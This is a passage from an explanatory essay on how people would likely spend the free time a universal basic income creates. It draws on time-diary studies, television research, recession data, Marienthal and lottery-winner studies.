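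Neither piece of evidence is conclusive. Kimbrough compared different men at one point in time rather than following the same men, and those who stay out of work for years may have been keener on games, or in worse health, from the start. A man who has lost his job is also short of money and may be ashamed of being unemployed, whereas someone who chose to stop working on a secure income might be neither. Researchers would need to study people who have plenty of free time without the distress of losing a job.

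### Caplan's fear of anomie

The economist Bryan Caplan thinks that more leisure would harm many of the people who took it. In *From UBI to Anomie*, a 2021 blog post, he describes American men of prime working age who don't work, study or look for a job. According to the researchers he cites, these men reported spending more than five hours a day in front of screens and did not use their free time to help more at home. Caplan sees anomie in their lives, the sociologist Émile Durkheim's term for the loss of shared norms that give people direction. He asks why a UBI would not lead to more lives like these, since it would surely lead more men to leave paid work.

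Readers of Econlib, which first published the post, replied that these men are not a random sample. Chronic pain, for example, may keep someone both out of work and in front of a screen. Another reader suggested that the men watch screens to numb the distress of failing to find a job, which a UBI might reduce. A third asked for evidence that they suffer from anomie at all. The time diaries record how long the men watch, but not whether they are in despair or fairly content.

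One commenter offered a better version of Caplan's worry. He recalled that the economist Brad DeLong had once joked about having to choose between economics and the computer game *Civilization*. A secure income might not tempt an established professor, but it could distract a 20-year-old for just long enough that they miss the age when people usually settle down to a career. A small push at that age would be enough, even for someone who isn't in despair. If this is right, a UBI would affect the young most, which researchers could test.

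Caplan also argues that adults who cannot support themselves have shown poor judgement about their own interests, so taxpayers may attach conditions to their help, a position he calls "Ward Paternalism". Milton Friedman rejected such conditions in 1968, when he argued for a negative income tax. He wrote that taxpayers might have a right to control how the poor spend the money, but that using that right was "neither prudent nor noble", because it weakened people's self-reliance and turned welfare workers into policemen. Caplan's argument also fits a UBI awkwardly, since people who support themselves would receive one too.

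### Is more leisure a bad result?

In the OpenResearch trial, recipients spent most of the time they took off work on leisure. Peter Jacobsen, an economist writing in FEE's *The Largest Study Ever on UBI Was Just Conducted* (2024), considered this disappointing for anyone who had hoped to unleash creativity. Other economists were not alarmed. Eva Vivalt, who helped run the trial, said the result "just shows what people's actual preferences are" (Baggott, 2024, *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study*). She told CBS News, for *Here's what a Sam Altman-backed basic income experiment found*, that it is positive if people value the extra time. Boehm (2024), in *Bad News for Universal Basic Income*, quotes Damon Jones, an economist at the University of Chicago, who wrote that free time is good and that recipients had used some of their money to get it.

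Vivalt and Jones apply revealed preference more consistently than Caplan does. If choices are a good guide to what people want, they are also some evidence of what is good for them. An earlier draft by Aguiar, Bils and colleagues (2018) gives this some support, finding that young men reported being happier even as they worked less. Caplan can reply that people often choose badly, and that a habit can feel pleasant for years before it does harm. Erik Hurst, a co-author of the draft, worried about this and expected men who gamed through their twenties to face poor job prospects in their thirties and forties.

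Eric Boehm, the journalist who quoted Jones, would happily let recipients play games all day if the money fell from the sky, but not at the taxpayer's expense. The tax example from the first section illustrates his objection. Workers there paid for their own grants through a 32 percent tax, so someone earning $20 an hour kept $13.60. A worker who values a free hour at $15 takes it and comes out $1.40 ahead, but the tax fund loses $6.40, leaving everyone together $5 worse off. This problem does not arise in a pilot that a donor funds without a tax, because the recipient gives up the whole wage.

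### Feeding the surfer

The philosopher Philippe Van Parijs defends paying people who would do nothing but play. His usual example comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who wrote in 1988 that people who surf all day off Malibu "must find a way to support themselves", as *Why Surfers Should Not Matter* (2023) recounts. Rawls counted leisure as a benefit, so in his view the surfers' extra free time was already their share of good things. Van Parijs answered in *Why Surfers Should Be Fed* (1991) that a just society should give everyone the greatest possible real freedom to live as they wish, including the means to do so. He would pay the income to each person "even if she is not willing to work", as a definition in *Justifying Basic Income* (1996) puts it.

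The obvious objection is that surfers would live off other people's labour. Van Parijs replies that good jobs are scarce, and that people who hold them have an advantage they did not wholly earn. If a job pays $40,000 and equally able people would do it for $30,000, the extra $10,000 resembles rent on inherited land to which everyone had an equal claim. The state may tax that advantage and share it out, and the surfer's share compensates him for leaving a scarce job to someone else. The argument is weaker where jobs are plentiful, because there is less advantage to share.

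A generous basic income needs many people to go on working and paying tax, so Van Parijs combines the unconditional payment with support for a strong work ethic, as *Should surfers be ostracized?* (Birnbaum, 2011) discusses. The law would leave surfers free to surf, but public opinion would encourage them to do something useful.

In 1996 the British economist Anthony Atkinson proposed a compromise called a participation income. The state would pay it to individuals without a means test, but recipients would have to contribute to society. They could do this through paid work, self-employment, approved education or training, looking for work, caring for children or frail relatives, or recognised voluntary work. People who were too ill to work or past pension age would also qualify. The scheme would exclude few people apart from those who chose full-time leisure. Atkinson thought that supporters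 of a basic income might have to give up unconditional payment to win political backing.

A participation income would in effect pay people to do much of what supporters of a UBI hope they will do. But officials would have to check that people were doing it, which brings back Friedman's objection. Jurgen De Wispelaere and Lindsay Stirton argued in 2007 that such checks would be either costly and intrusive or so loose that almost anyone could pass. Creative work would be especially hard to check. Someone who spends three years writing a first novel at home has no employer, college or charity to vouch for them, and until the book is finished, an official would find it hard to tell whether they were writing or watching films.

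## Television and the free time gained since 1965

Americans have gained several hours of free time a week since the 1960s without a basic income, and time diaries show roughly how they used it. Aguiar and Hurst (2007), in *Measuring Trends in Leisure*, combined five American diary surveys taken between 1965 and 2003. They studied adults aged 21 to 65 who had not retired, and adjusted for changes in age, education and parenthood, because a population with fewer children has more free time even if nobody changes their habits.

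### How much free time people gained

The average adult did about as much paid work in 2003 as in 1965, so subtracting paid hours from the week shows almost no gain in leisure. But "all time away from work is not equal", as Hurst said in an interview for Postrel's *The Work You Do When You're Not at Work*. Aguiar and Hurst therefore counted home production, such as laundry, separately from leisure. They also used four definitions of leisure, each with its own result, because people disagree about whether activities like gardening or bathing a baby count. The table gives the changes from their 2006 working paper, in hours a week.

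| What counts as leisure | Everyone | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Television, reading, socialising, sport and other recreation, plus gardening, pets and playing with children | +5.1 | +6.4 | +3.8 |
| All of the above, plus sleep, meals and personal care | +5.6 | +6.4 | +4.9 |
| All of the above, plus other child care | +6.9 | +7.9 | +6.0 |
| Everything except paid work and housework | about +8 | +7.9 | +7.7 |

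Even the smallest of these gains, 5.1 hours a week, is about 44 minutes a day, or more than six extra weeks of holiday a year. The OpenResearch grant reduced work by 1.3 to 1.4 hours a week, just over a quarter of that gain.

Men and women gained free time in different ways. Men's time at work, including commuting and breaks, fell by 11.6 hours a week, while they did 3.7 hours more housework, shopping and repairs. Women cut their housework and shopping by 11.1 hours and added between three and five hours of paid work, depending on whether breaks and commuting count. Women therefore used part of the time they saved to earn money, and some built careers, which supports the view that people do not automatically turn spare hours into leisure. But a basic income would make earning less urgent, so it might not have the same effect.

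Much of men's gain in leisure came from the growing share of men without jobs. In the sample, 97 percent of men had jobs in 1965 and 87 percent in 2003. Men without jobs had 29 more hours of leisure a week than men with jobs, counting child care as leisure. The ten-point fall in employment therefore added about three hours to men's average weekly leisure, or 60 percent of their gain. Employed men gained nearly four hours.

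### Did leisure really rise that much?

Ramey (2007), in *How Much has Leisure Really Increased Since 1965?*, argued that Aguiar and Hurst had overstated the gain. They counted meals and breaks at work as work in the early surveys, but the 2003 survey put most of them under eating and drinking. A worker who ate a half-hour lunch at their desk every workday in both periods would therefore seem to have gained two and a half hours of leisure a week. Similarly, the early surveys treated raking leaves and cleaning the pool as home maintenance, while the 2003 survey combined them with gardening.

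Ramey also disagreed about what counts as leisure. In a 1985 survey, people rated their enjoyment of various activities from 0 to 10. Paid work averaged 7, gardening 7.1, pet care 6 and yard work 5. She saw no reason to call yard work leisure when people liked it less than their jobs. In her corrected estimates, leisure rose by one to four hours a week for men and three to five for women.

Aguiar and Hurst's later paper, *The Increase in Leisure Inequality* (2008), reported a core measure of leisure that leaves out meals, gardening, pets and children, and so avoids most of these disputes. It rose by 4.6 hours a week, from about 31 to about 35. The rise was 3.7 hours for women, well inside Ramey's range, and 5.6 hours for men, still above it. A gain of three to five hours for the average adult seems a reasonable reading of both papers.

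The 1965 data are also less reliable than the later data. The 1965 survey produced fewer than 1,900 usable diaries, against more than 34,000 for 2003 to 2005. Nearly two-fifths of its respondents came from Jackson, Michigan. All respondents filled in their diaries in late autumn or spring, so none described a summer holiday. Aguiar and Hurst repeated their analysis without the Jackson diaries and got similar results.

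### How much of the gain went to television

Kiplinger's *Relax a Little* estimates that television took up roughly two-thirds of the free time gained since 1965. In *Bowling Alone* (2000), the political scientist Robert Putnam used earlier work by John Robinson and Geoffrey Godbey to estimate that Americans gained about six hours of leisure a week between 1965 and 1995 and spent almost all of them watching television.

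Very little of the gain went to learning or public life. Aguiar and Hurst found that time spent on education rose by about half an hour a week between 1965 and 2003, while time spent on churchgoing, volunteering, clubs and other civic activities fell by about half an hour. On their broadest definition of leisure, education accounted for about one-sixteenth of the gain.

Their 2008 paper gives more detail on how men spent their time after 1985. The figures below are hours a week for men aged 21 to 65, excluding students and retired people.

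| Activity | 1985 | 2003–05 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Television | 15.1 | 18.1 | +3.0 |
| Socialising | 7.6 | 6.8 | −0.8 |
| Reading | 3.1 | 1.9 | −1.2 |
| Exercise and sport | 3.1 | 2.8 | −0.3 |
| Hobbies and other entertainment | 1.7 | 2.3 | +0.6 |
| Education and training | 0.7 | 0.9 | +0.2 |
| Religious and civic activities | 1.7 | 1.7 | 0.0 |

Men's television viewing grew by 3.0 hours, but their total time on the five leisure activities at the top of the table, including television, grew by only 1.3 hours. The extra viewing came partly from time they had spent reading and seeing other people. Television's share of the five activities rose from just under half to 57 percent.

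The hobbies category combines arts and crafts and playing an instrument with listening to music, going to the cinema and using a computer for fun, so its growth doesn't necessarily mean that people made more things. Home computers spread quickly over these twenty years and may well explain much of the extra 36 minutes. Even if men had spent the whole 2.3 hours making things, that would have been about an eighth of the time they spent watching television.

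It is hard to say that the gain in free time went to television, because the number of channels and programmes also grew greatly, and people might have watched more even if they had gained no free time. College-educated men are a good test of this, because they lost free time after 1985.

### Who gained the time

Almost all of the average gain came before 1985. Crooked Timber (2007), a group blog by academics, pointed out that most of it came between 1965 and 1975, and that most measures changed little after 1985. On the two narrowest definitions of leisure, women's leisure peaked in 1985 or 1993 and then fell. Aguiar and Hurst suspect that much of this fall came from a change in method, since the 2003 survey recorded child care more carefully. On the narrowest definition, women without children had about as much leisure in 2003 as in 1993, while women with children appeared to lose more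 than five hours a week.

After 1985, a gap in leisure grew between men with different levels of education, which the average does not show. In 1965, college graduates and men who had only finished high school had almost the same amount of leisure, counting sleep and meals as leisure. Between 1985 and 2003–05, men who had not finished high school gained about eight hours a week, and college graduates lost about six. The gap remains after Ramey's corrections. Lower employment explains only about a quarter of the increase in the gap between men with and without education beyond high school.

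Men with no more than a high school education watched 4.5 more hours of television a week than in 1985, although their total leisure rose by only 2.5 hours. More educated men watched 2.7 hours more, even though their leisure fell by 2.8 hours. So the extra viewing can't simply be a result of having more free time.

Among men with jobs in 2003–05, the less educated had 3.9 more hours of leisure a week than the more educated, after adjusting for age and family, and watched four more hours of television. The more educated read and exercised more and slept less, but those differences cancelled out. The less educated spent 0.3 hours a week on education or training, compared with 1.3 for the more educated.

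A grant of the same size would replace a larger share of a low earner's pay, so a UBI would probably free more hours among people with less education. Their past use of free time suggests that many of these hours would go to television. Aguiar and Hurst do not settle why the education groups differ. One explanation they consider is that entertainment became cheaper and better, but they note that this leaves open why educated people did not respond in the same way. Another is that people who value free time more may choose less schooling. A hard physical job, poor health or a lack of money for other pastimes could also explain some of the difference.

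The extra leisure may also have been of lower quality. *Leisure Inequality in the United States* (2012) used the order and timing of activities in the diaries to judge the quality of leisure, including whether people spent it with someone else and whether it came in long or short stretches. Less-educated Americans gained leisure relative to others, but its quality fell relative to that of others' leisure, and television alone did not account for this. Short stretches are poorly suited to writing a novel or learning a trade, but a basic income that let someone give up a whole shift would provide a longer one.

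### An average day in 2025

In 2025 Americans averaged 5.16 hours of leisure and sports a day, including 2.61 hours of television, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. These figures include students and retired people, so they are not directly comparable with the ones above. Since 2015, daily television time has fallen from about 2.8 hours and socialising from 41 minutes to 35, while games and leisure computer use have risen from 25 minutes to 37. The rise in games and computer use roughly matches the fall in television, so one kind of screen time seems to have replaced another, though the diaries don't record scrolling done while watching television.

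People averaged 26 minutes a day on educational activities and seven minutes on volunteering. Most of the education was ordinary schooling. People aged 15 to 19 averaged almost three and a half hours a day, those aged 35 to 44 about five minutes, and those aged 45 to 54 less than two minutes. On an average day 74 percent of people watched television, 8.5 percent did something educational and 5.3 percent volunteered. Those who volunteered spent more than two hours on it, but they were too few to raise the average much.

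Weekends give a rough idea of what people do when they work less. On an average weekend day or holiday, Americans spent 3.15 fewer hours on work and 0.37 fewer hours on education than on weekdays, which freed about three and a half hours.

| Use of the freed time | Extra hours a day at weekends |
|---|---|
| Sleep | 0.92 |
| Television | 0.94 |
| Socialising | 0.48 |
| Other leisure and sports | 0.46 |
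| Household activities | 0.38 |
| Religious, civic and volunteer activities | 0.24 |

Television took up a little over a quarter of the freed time, and leisure as a whole took up just over half. Volunteering did not rise, and almost all of the increase in the last row was religious. Weekends are an imperfect stand-in for a life with less work, because people use them to recover from the week, and courses and banks are less likely to be open. Weekends are also probably more sociable than the spare weekdays of someone living on a basic income, because friends are free too.

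The 2025 figures include no diaries for 30 September to 11 November because a federal government shutdown stopped all interviews from 1 October to 12 November. The Bureau gave extra weight to diaries from the rest of the quarter to compensate. It says that time use has varied little by season in the past, but that it cannot measure the effect of the missing diaries. They are unlikely to change a figure like 2.61 hours of television by much, but they matter more for rare activities.

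### Is the pattern American?

Other industrialised countries have seen similar trends in work and leisure to the United States. In *Trends in Time Allocation* (2012), José Ignacio Gimenez-Nadal and Almudena Sevilla used diaries going back to the 1970s from seven of them, including Britain, France and Canada. They found that men's paid work generally fell, that women's housework fell, and that in many of these countries less-educated people had a growing advantage in leisure. Jonathan Gershuny had earlier reported a similar gap in Britain, using diaries from 1961, 1983–84 and 2001.

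Norway is a useful case because its official diary surveys go back to 1971 and it has had short working hours and a generous welfare state for most of that time. Norwegians had about an hour more free time a day in 2010 than in 1971, and their television viewing rose by most of an hour. People with a good safety net also put much of their new free time into watching television, though a welfare state that expects people to work is quite different from a UBI.

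The share of leisure spent on television varies by country. In a 2009 comparison of 18 countries, the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, found that people spent about 36 percent of their leisure on television and radio at home. The share was about a quarter in New Zealand and almost half in Mexico. People in Turkey spent about a third of their leisure seeing friends. So a national habit of visiting people, or a shortage of other things to do, can considerably change how people divide their leisure. Television was still the largest single leisure activity in most of these countries.

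### What television replaced

The American diaries cannot show what people did before television, because more than nine in ten American households already owned a set by 1965. To see what television replaced, researchers have looked for places where it arrived late.

In the 1950s the psychologist Hilde Himmelweit and two colleagues compared English children with and without a television at home. In Norwich they also questioned children before and after the local transmitter opened. In *Television and the Child* (1958), they reported that television mainly replaced time spent on radio, cinema and comics, which offered similar entertainment. Children read fewer books at first but later went back to them. This suggests that without television, people would spend much of their current viewing time on other leisure consumption.

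The best-known study of this kind took place in British Columbia, Canada. In the early 1970s one small town there still had no television because the signal did not reach its valley, though it was otherwise much like its neighbours. Tannis MacBeth Williams, a psychologist, learned that the town was about to get reception, and she and her colleagues went there in 1973, before it arrived. They called the town Notel and compared it with two similar towns, Unitel, which had one Canadian channel, and Multitel, which also had the three big American networks. They ran tests in all three towns and repeated them two years later.

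The comparison towns make it possible to separate the effects of television from those of other changes. If children's scores fell equally in every town, the cause would probably be something like a new test or a change in the schools, but if they fell only in Notel, it would most likely be the new television signal.

In the test of creativity, children named as many uses as they could for everyday objects, such as a newspaper. Before television, children in Notel came up with more ideas than children in the other towns. Two years later their advantage had disappeared. Williams and her colleagues found no such effect on vocabulary or on copying patterns with blocks. Young children in Notel had also been more fluent readers than those in the other towns, and this advantage shrank.

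The researchers also asked people which local activities they took part in, such as sports, clubs, dances and suppers. Before television, Notel's residents took part in more of them than people in the other towns did. After television came, their participation fell, most clearly in sport, although the town offered about as many activities as before.

Williams published the full results in *The Impact of Television* (1986). They are suggestive, because the changes went in the direction that critics of television would predict and Notel came to resemble towns that already had it. But Notel had fewer than a thousand people, so each school year had few children. More importantly, the study followed only one town as it first got television, so if a good teacher left or the main employer cut jobs between 1973 and 1975, that would look like an effect of television. The uses test also measures how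 quickly children produce ideas, which is very different from finishing a painting or starting a company.

The economist Benjamin Olken later studied villages on the Indonesian island of Java, where mountains block television signals from some villages and not others. In *Do Television and Radio Destroy Social Capital?* (2009), he found that each additional channel a village could receive was associated with about 7 percent fewer kinds of social group and with adults attending about 11 percent fewer group meetings. These differences are modest, but they come from hundreds of villages and match what happened to the clubs and sports in Notel.

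The evidence on learning is less gloomy. The American government stopped licensing new television stations between 1948 and 1952, so some cities got television several years after others, for reasons that had little to do with how well their children did at school. In *Preschool Television Viewing and Adolescent Test Scores* (2008), the economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro used these delays to compare the 1965 test scores of pupils who had grown up with television from an early age with those of pupils who had not. The scores came from a national survey of several hundred thousand children.

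Gentzkow and Shapiro estimated that each extra year of television before school raised adolescents' test scores by about 0.02 standard deviations, or two points on a test with a standard deviation of 100. They could rule out a loss of more than about three points a year. Television is therefore unlikely to have badly damaged children's learning, but the results don't show that it helped much either, and tests measure knowledge rather than creativity.

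The gains were largest for children whose parents did not mainly speak English at home, and for children whose mothers had not finished high school. Gentzkow and Shapiro think this is because the effect of television depends on what it replaces. An hour of television could give language practice to a child who would otherwise have heard little English, but it could be a loss for a child whose parents would have read aloud.

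## How retirees, people without jobs and lottery winners spend their time

The trends since 1965 mostly reflect people who had jobs and gained only a few free hours a week. A UBI large enough to live on would let people stop working altogether, and some groups already live without a wage or need one much less. Retirees have a secure income, but they are old. People who lose their jobs are of working age and have whole weekdays free, but they are short of money and usually want to work again. Lottery winners are financially the most similar to UBI recipients, because they get their money whether or not they work, and chance decides who wins.

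### Retirees

A pension is the closest thing to a UBI that most rich countries already pay. It arrives every month for life, recipients don't have to look for work, and few are ashamed to receive it. Almost everyone who lives long enough retires, so retirees are also less unusual as a group than the long-term unemployed.

In 2025 Americans aged 65 to 74 averaged 6.90 hours of leisure and sports a day, including 4.20 hours of television, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. They spent about two minutes a day on education. Some still had jobs, and the group averaged a little over an hour of work a day. Comparing them with people ten years younger gives a rough idea of how people use their time when they stop working.

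| Hours a day, 2025 | Ages 55–64 | Ages 65–74 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid work | 3.83 | 1.14 | −2.69 |
| All leisure and sports | 5.21 | 6.90 | +1.69 |
| – Television | 3.06 | 4.20 | +1.14 |
| – Reading | 0.21 | 0.46 | +0.25 |
| – Games and leisure computer use | 0.26 | 0.43 | +0.17 |
| – Socialising | 0.66 | 0.55 | −0.11 |
| Household activities | 2.18 | 2.74 | +0.56 |
| Organisational, civic and religious activities | 0.28 | 0.46 | +0.18 |
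| Education | 0.04 | 0.03 | −0.01 |

The older group worked 2.69 fewer hours a day. Leisure took up about 63 percent of the time this freed, and television alone took up 42 percent, a larger share than it takes of the extra time people have at weekends. Reading more than doubled, but this added only a quarter of an hour a day, compared with more than an hour for television. The group also spent slightly less time seeing friends and family, despite having much more time for it.

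The Bureau's annual release groups volunteering with religious and civic activities in its figures by age. People aged 65 to 74 spent 28 minutes a day on the group, including about 12 minutes on volunteering if its share was the same as in the whole population. They spent another 26 minutes a day on other leisure, which includes most arts and hobbies but also outings, listening to music and travel to leisure activities. That was only three minutes more than people aged 55 to 64 spent, so retirement does not seem to lead to much painting or making music. Some creative work could still be counted under household activities, which include gardening, decorating and home repairs.

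The two age groups were born about ten years apart, so part of the difference may come from their upbringing rather than from retirement. Retirees also differ from most people who would receive a UBI. Some are ill or tire easily, which makes television more attractive than active hobbies such as carpentry. Studying is also less useful for a career at 68 than at 28, because few working years remain after graduation, so retirees' choices are a poor guide to whether young people would enrol in college. They are more informative about hobbies and volunteering, which can be worthwhile without a long career ahead, and the gains in those activities are small.

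### Ten lost hours in a recession

People who lose work in a recession are younger than retirees. *Time Use during the Great Recession* (Aguiar, Hurst and Karabarbounis, 2013) is the best study of how they use the time. Its 2011 working-paper version, *Time Use During Recessions*, gives the detailed figures, based on diaries from 2003 to 2010 by 76,203 Americans aged 18 to 65.

Comparing diaries from before and during the recession overstates how much of the lost work time went to leisure, because leisure was already rising and housework already falling before the recession. Average paid work fell by about two hours a week between 2006–08 and 2009–10, and leisure rose by about 1.7 hours, which suggests that leisure absorbed around 80 percent of the lost work. But some of that extra leisure would have come anyway, and housework that held steady was higher than it would have been without the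 recession.

The economists avoided this problem by comparing states. In an invented example, leisure is rising everywhere by 0.3 hours a week for reasons unrelated to the recession. In one state, work falls by four hours and leisure rises by 2.3. In another, work falls by one hour and leisure rises by 0.8. The first state lost three more hours of work and gained 1.5 more hours of leisure, so half of the lost work went to leisure. The general trend doesn't affect this result because it is the same in both states. Dividing the total rise in leisure by the total fall in work would give 62 percent, because that includes the trend.

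For each activity j, the economists estimated the equation

change in time on j = trend_j − β_j × (change in paid work)

across all the states and the District of Columbia, with each state's diaries grouped into two-year periods. β_j is the share of each lost hour of work that goes to activity j. The shares add up to 1 because everyone still has 24 hours in a day. The method assumes that the trend was the same everywhere, and the results changed little when the economists let each state have its own.

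In the published version, people spent roughly 30 percent of their lost work hours on home production, roughly 50 percent on leisure and between 2 and 6 percent on job search. The working paper's estimate for job search was only about 1 percent.

| Use of ten lost hours | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Sleep | 123 |
| Television | 73 |
| Other leisure, such as exercise, music, computer use and hobbies | 93 |
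| Socialising | 23 |
| Meals and personal care | −14 |
| Cooking, cleaning, laundry and similar work | 76 |
| Shopping and services | 48 |
| Home repairs and gardening | 41 |
| Care of other adults | 23 |
| Child care | 33 |
| Education | 30 |
| Own medical care | 29 |
| Religious and civic activities | 12 |
| Job search | 6 |
| Informal paid work | 3 |

For every ten hours of lost work time, people spent about 12 minutes, or 2 percent, on hobbies, defined as arts, collecting and writing. Adding education brings the productive use to about 42 minutes, and informal paid work brings it to 45. The table does not include new businesses, because someone who opened a shop after losing a job would count as working again.

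These figures give the optimists some support. Education took up only about 1.5 percent of people's time outside paid work, but about 5 percent of the hours they lost from work. Television took up about 13 percent of their time outside paid work and 12 percent of the lost hours. By this measure, people turned to study more than their previous habits would suggest, and to television no more than usual. The education estimate is very uncertain, though. Its margin of error runs from just below zero to about 11 percent, and the economists' separate estimates are about 6 percent for men and slightly below zero for women.

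The shares also varied widely between periods. Between 2007–08 and 2009–10, when the recession was at its worst, 44 percent of lost hours went to leisure, 6 percent to television and 2 percent to education. Between 2005–06 and 2007–08, when national unemployment hardly changed, 65 percent went to leisure, 26 percent to television and 11 percent to education. The economists suggest that different kinds of people lose hours in good and bad times, or that a deep recession itself changes how people use their time. The calmer years might be a better guide to a UBI introduced in ordinary times, and in those years larger shares of lost hours went to both television and education.

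People who lose a job in a recession have less money, so they have good reason to cook instead of eating out and to fix the car themselves. Someone who cuts their hours because they have a UBI would feel less of this pressure, and might spend more of the extra time on leisure and less on chores like these. Evidence from Japan and South Korea supports this. Both countries shortened the standard working week by law, Japan around 1990 and South Korea in the early 2000s. Lee, Kawaguchi and Hamermesh compared diaries from before and after, and found that people spent the extra time on leisure and personal care and did no more housework. These workers kept their jobs and had a lasting increase in free time, so in these respects they are more like people on a UBI than the unemployed are.

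Aguiar and colleagues found that Americans who still had jobs used their lost work hours in much the same way, with 54 percent going to leisure, 29 percent to home production and 6 percent to education. This matters because many people would probably respond to a UBI by working a little less rather than by quitting.

### Marienthal

The classic study of life without work is *Die Arbeitslosen von Marienthal* (1933), by Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel. Marienthal was a village near Vienna whose textile factory closed around 1930. By the winter of 1931–32, when the study took place, about three-quarters of its 478 families had nobody in regular work. The researchers and their helpers lived among the villagers, ran clothing collections and medical consultations to win their trust, and asked people to fill in time sheets.

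People read less and took less part in politics, although the researchers had thought that unlimited time might lead them to do more of both. Loans from the workers' library fell by about half between 1929 and 1931, even though the library had stopped charging, and political clubs lost members. Men walked slowly along the main street, often stopping, and many could hardly say afterwards what they had done with the day. The women had just as much to do and less money to run their households on, so the researchers described them as unpaid rather than unemployed.

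Marienthal is strong evidence that free time alone does not make people study or take part in public life, but it is much weaker evidence about a UBI. The families lived on relief that came to a fraction of their old wages and later ran out, and claimants could lose it if they earned money from casual work. A UBI would not run out or be withdrawn when people earned money. The villagers had also lost their jobs all at once, in a place with no other employer, and had little hope of finding new ones. Jahoda later argued that a job gives people more than pay, including a structure for the day, regular contact with others and a sense of shared purpose. If she was right, some people who left work on a comfortable income would still miss these things.

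### Furloughed workers in 2020

Furloughed workers in Britain had free time without the poverty of Marienthal. From March 2020 the government paid millions of working-age people whose employers had sent them home 80 percent of their wages, up to £2,500 a month. They kept their jobs and could not work for their employer while furloughed, but they were free to train or volunteer.

In *Furloughing* (2020), Adams-Prassl, Boneva and colleagues reported that many furloughed workers broke the rule against working for their employer, especially men who could do their tasks from home. Some probably felt they had to, and others may have wanted to protect a job they expected to return to. Someone who left work on a lifelong UBI would not have that second reason.

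Lockdown makes the rest of furloughed workers' behaviour hard to interpret. Theatres, gyms, cafés and most classrooms were closed, parents had children at home, and friends could not visit. Workers who watched a lot of television, took online courses or baked bread may have done so because there was little else to do. American diaries are little help with the first weeks of the pandemic, because the Bureau stopped interviewing between mid-March and mid-May 2020, when most of the layoffs happened.

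### Men outside the labour force

Caplan's argument about anomie relied on figures by Nicholas Eberstadt and Evan Abramsky of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, for men of prime working age who neither have a job nor look for one. As quoted by Econlib, they found that these men averaged 12 minutes of paid work a day, almost six hours less than employed men. They spent almost seven and a half hours a day on socialising, relaxing and other leisure, nearly four hours more than employed men. The average American man aged 65 to 74 had about as much leisure in 2025, including sport.

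Eberstadt and Abramsky then split the group in two. Fewer than one in six of the men were students, who spent nearly six hours a day on their education and had less leisure than men with jobs. The rest, who were not in work, education or training, spent about 2,700 hours a year on leisure. The five hours a day of screen time that alarmed Caplan made up nearly 1,900 of those hours, almost as many as a full-time job. Unemployed men who were looking for work spent over 300 fewer hours a year on screens.

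Some men without jobs use the time to learn, but they are too few to change the average much. If one man in six studies for six hours a day and the others don't study, the group averages an hour a day. These men work nearly six hours a day less than men with jobs, so study would account for at most about a sixth of the difference.

The main problem, which Econlib's readers raised, is that men do not end up in this group by chance. Pain may be a large part of the reason. Eberstadt and Abramsky cite a 2017 study by the economist Alan Krueger, who found that almost half of the men outside the labour force took pain medication every day. Depression may also play a part, since it can lead people both to stop looking for work and to spend the day in front of a screen. Causation could also run the other way, because a man who spends years at home watching television may become less healthy and harder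 to employ.

The split between students and the rest is also weak evidence because it sorts men partly by how they spend their time, so the remaining group was bound to look idle. A fairer test would give randomly chosen people a lasting income and measure how many joined each group. Lotteries come close to the first part of this test.

### Lottery winners

People choose whether to play the lottery, but winning is a matter of chance. Economists can therefore compare people who won large prizes with similar players who won small prizes or nothing, and attribute later differences to the money. Winners are also of working age and mostly in ordinary health, and they get the money whatever they do next.

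In *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply*, Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues (2017) followed about 200,000 Swedish lottery players aged 21 to 64. To keep the comparison fair, they matched players with the same chance of winning. In one lottery, for example, they compared each big winner with up to 100 players of the same age and sex who held the same number of tickets in that month's draw.

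A prize of a million kronor, about $140,000, lowered the winner's yearly earnings by about 5.5 percent. Winners cut back on work almost at once, and the effect lasted more than ten years. They worked 1.3 fewer hours a week and were about two percentage points less likely to have a job. Cesarini and colleagues estimate that people who left work accounted for about 40 percent of the fall in earnings over the first five years, and the rest came mainly from shorter hours. Spread over 30 years at 2 percent interest, the prize is worth about $520 a month, in the range of a modest basic income.

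One of the lotteries paid some of its prizes as a monthly income of about $1,400 to $7,000 for 10 to 50 years. These winners responded in much the same way as those who got a lump sum, which makes it less likely that lottery results only reflect the excitement of sudden wealth.

Americans reacted more strongly. *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth* (Golosov, Graber and colleagues, 2023) used the tax records of 90,731 people who won at least $30,000 between 1999 and 2016, and compared winners with people who won in later years. Winners had about the same average earnings as other taxpayers, though they were more often single men. Their wages were about 10 percent lower in the year after the win. Each extra $100,000 reduced the chance that a winner had a job by 3.7 percentage points.

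To compare prizes with a regular income, the economists worked out how much each winner could spend every year if the money had to last a lifetime. For each extra dollar of this yearly income, households earned about 50 cents less, paid about 10 cents less tax on their earnings and spent about 60 cents more. Households in the poorest quarter cut their earnings by 31 cents and those in the richest quarter by 67 cents. But poorer winners were more likely to stop working altogether, with their chance of having a job falling by 5.2 percentage points for each $100,000, compared with 2.3 points for the richest quarter.

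The average prize was worth about $8,000 a year after tax, which is within the $6,000 to $12,000 range that Golosov and colleagues give for American UBI proposals. If their average effect on earnings held for a lifelong grant of $12,000 a year, a worker on $20 an hour would earn about $6,000 less a year by working about six fewer hours a week. For the poorest quarter, the reduction would be about three and a half hours a week.

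Both figures are well above the 1.3 to 1.4 hours a week in the OpenResearch trial, which also paid $12,000 a year. The main reason may be that the trial's payments stopped after three years, at a total of $36,000. The American winners cut their yearly earnings by about $2.30 for every $100 they won. At that rate and a wage of $20 an hour, $36,000 would reduce work by 0.8 hours a week. Winners of prizes below $300,000 cut their earnings by over $5.50 per $100, which would make the reduction 1.9 hours. The trial's result falls between the two. If this reasoning is right, short trials understate how much free time a permanent UBI would create, even without counting the effect of the taxes that fund it.

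Golosov and colleagues found smaller effects in Sweden and the Netherlands than in the United States, even with comparable measures, and they warn against applying one country's estimate to another.

### Do winners start businesses or study?

Winning the lottery led a few more American employees to start small businesses, but not larger ones. Among winners who had been employees, each extra $100,000 raised the share who moved into self-employment earning $15,000 a year or less by about half a percentage point, from about 3.4% to 3.9%. The share who moved into self-employment that earned more stayed at about 1%. Winners' total income from self-employment fell, so the new businesses did not make up for the income lost when other self-employed winners worked fewer hours.

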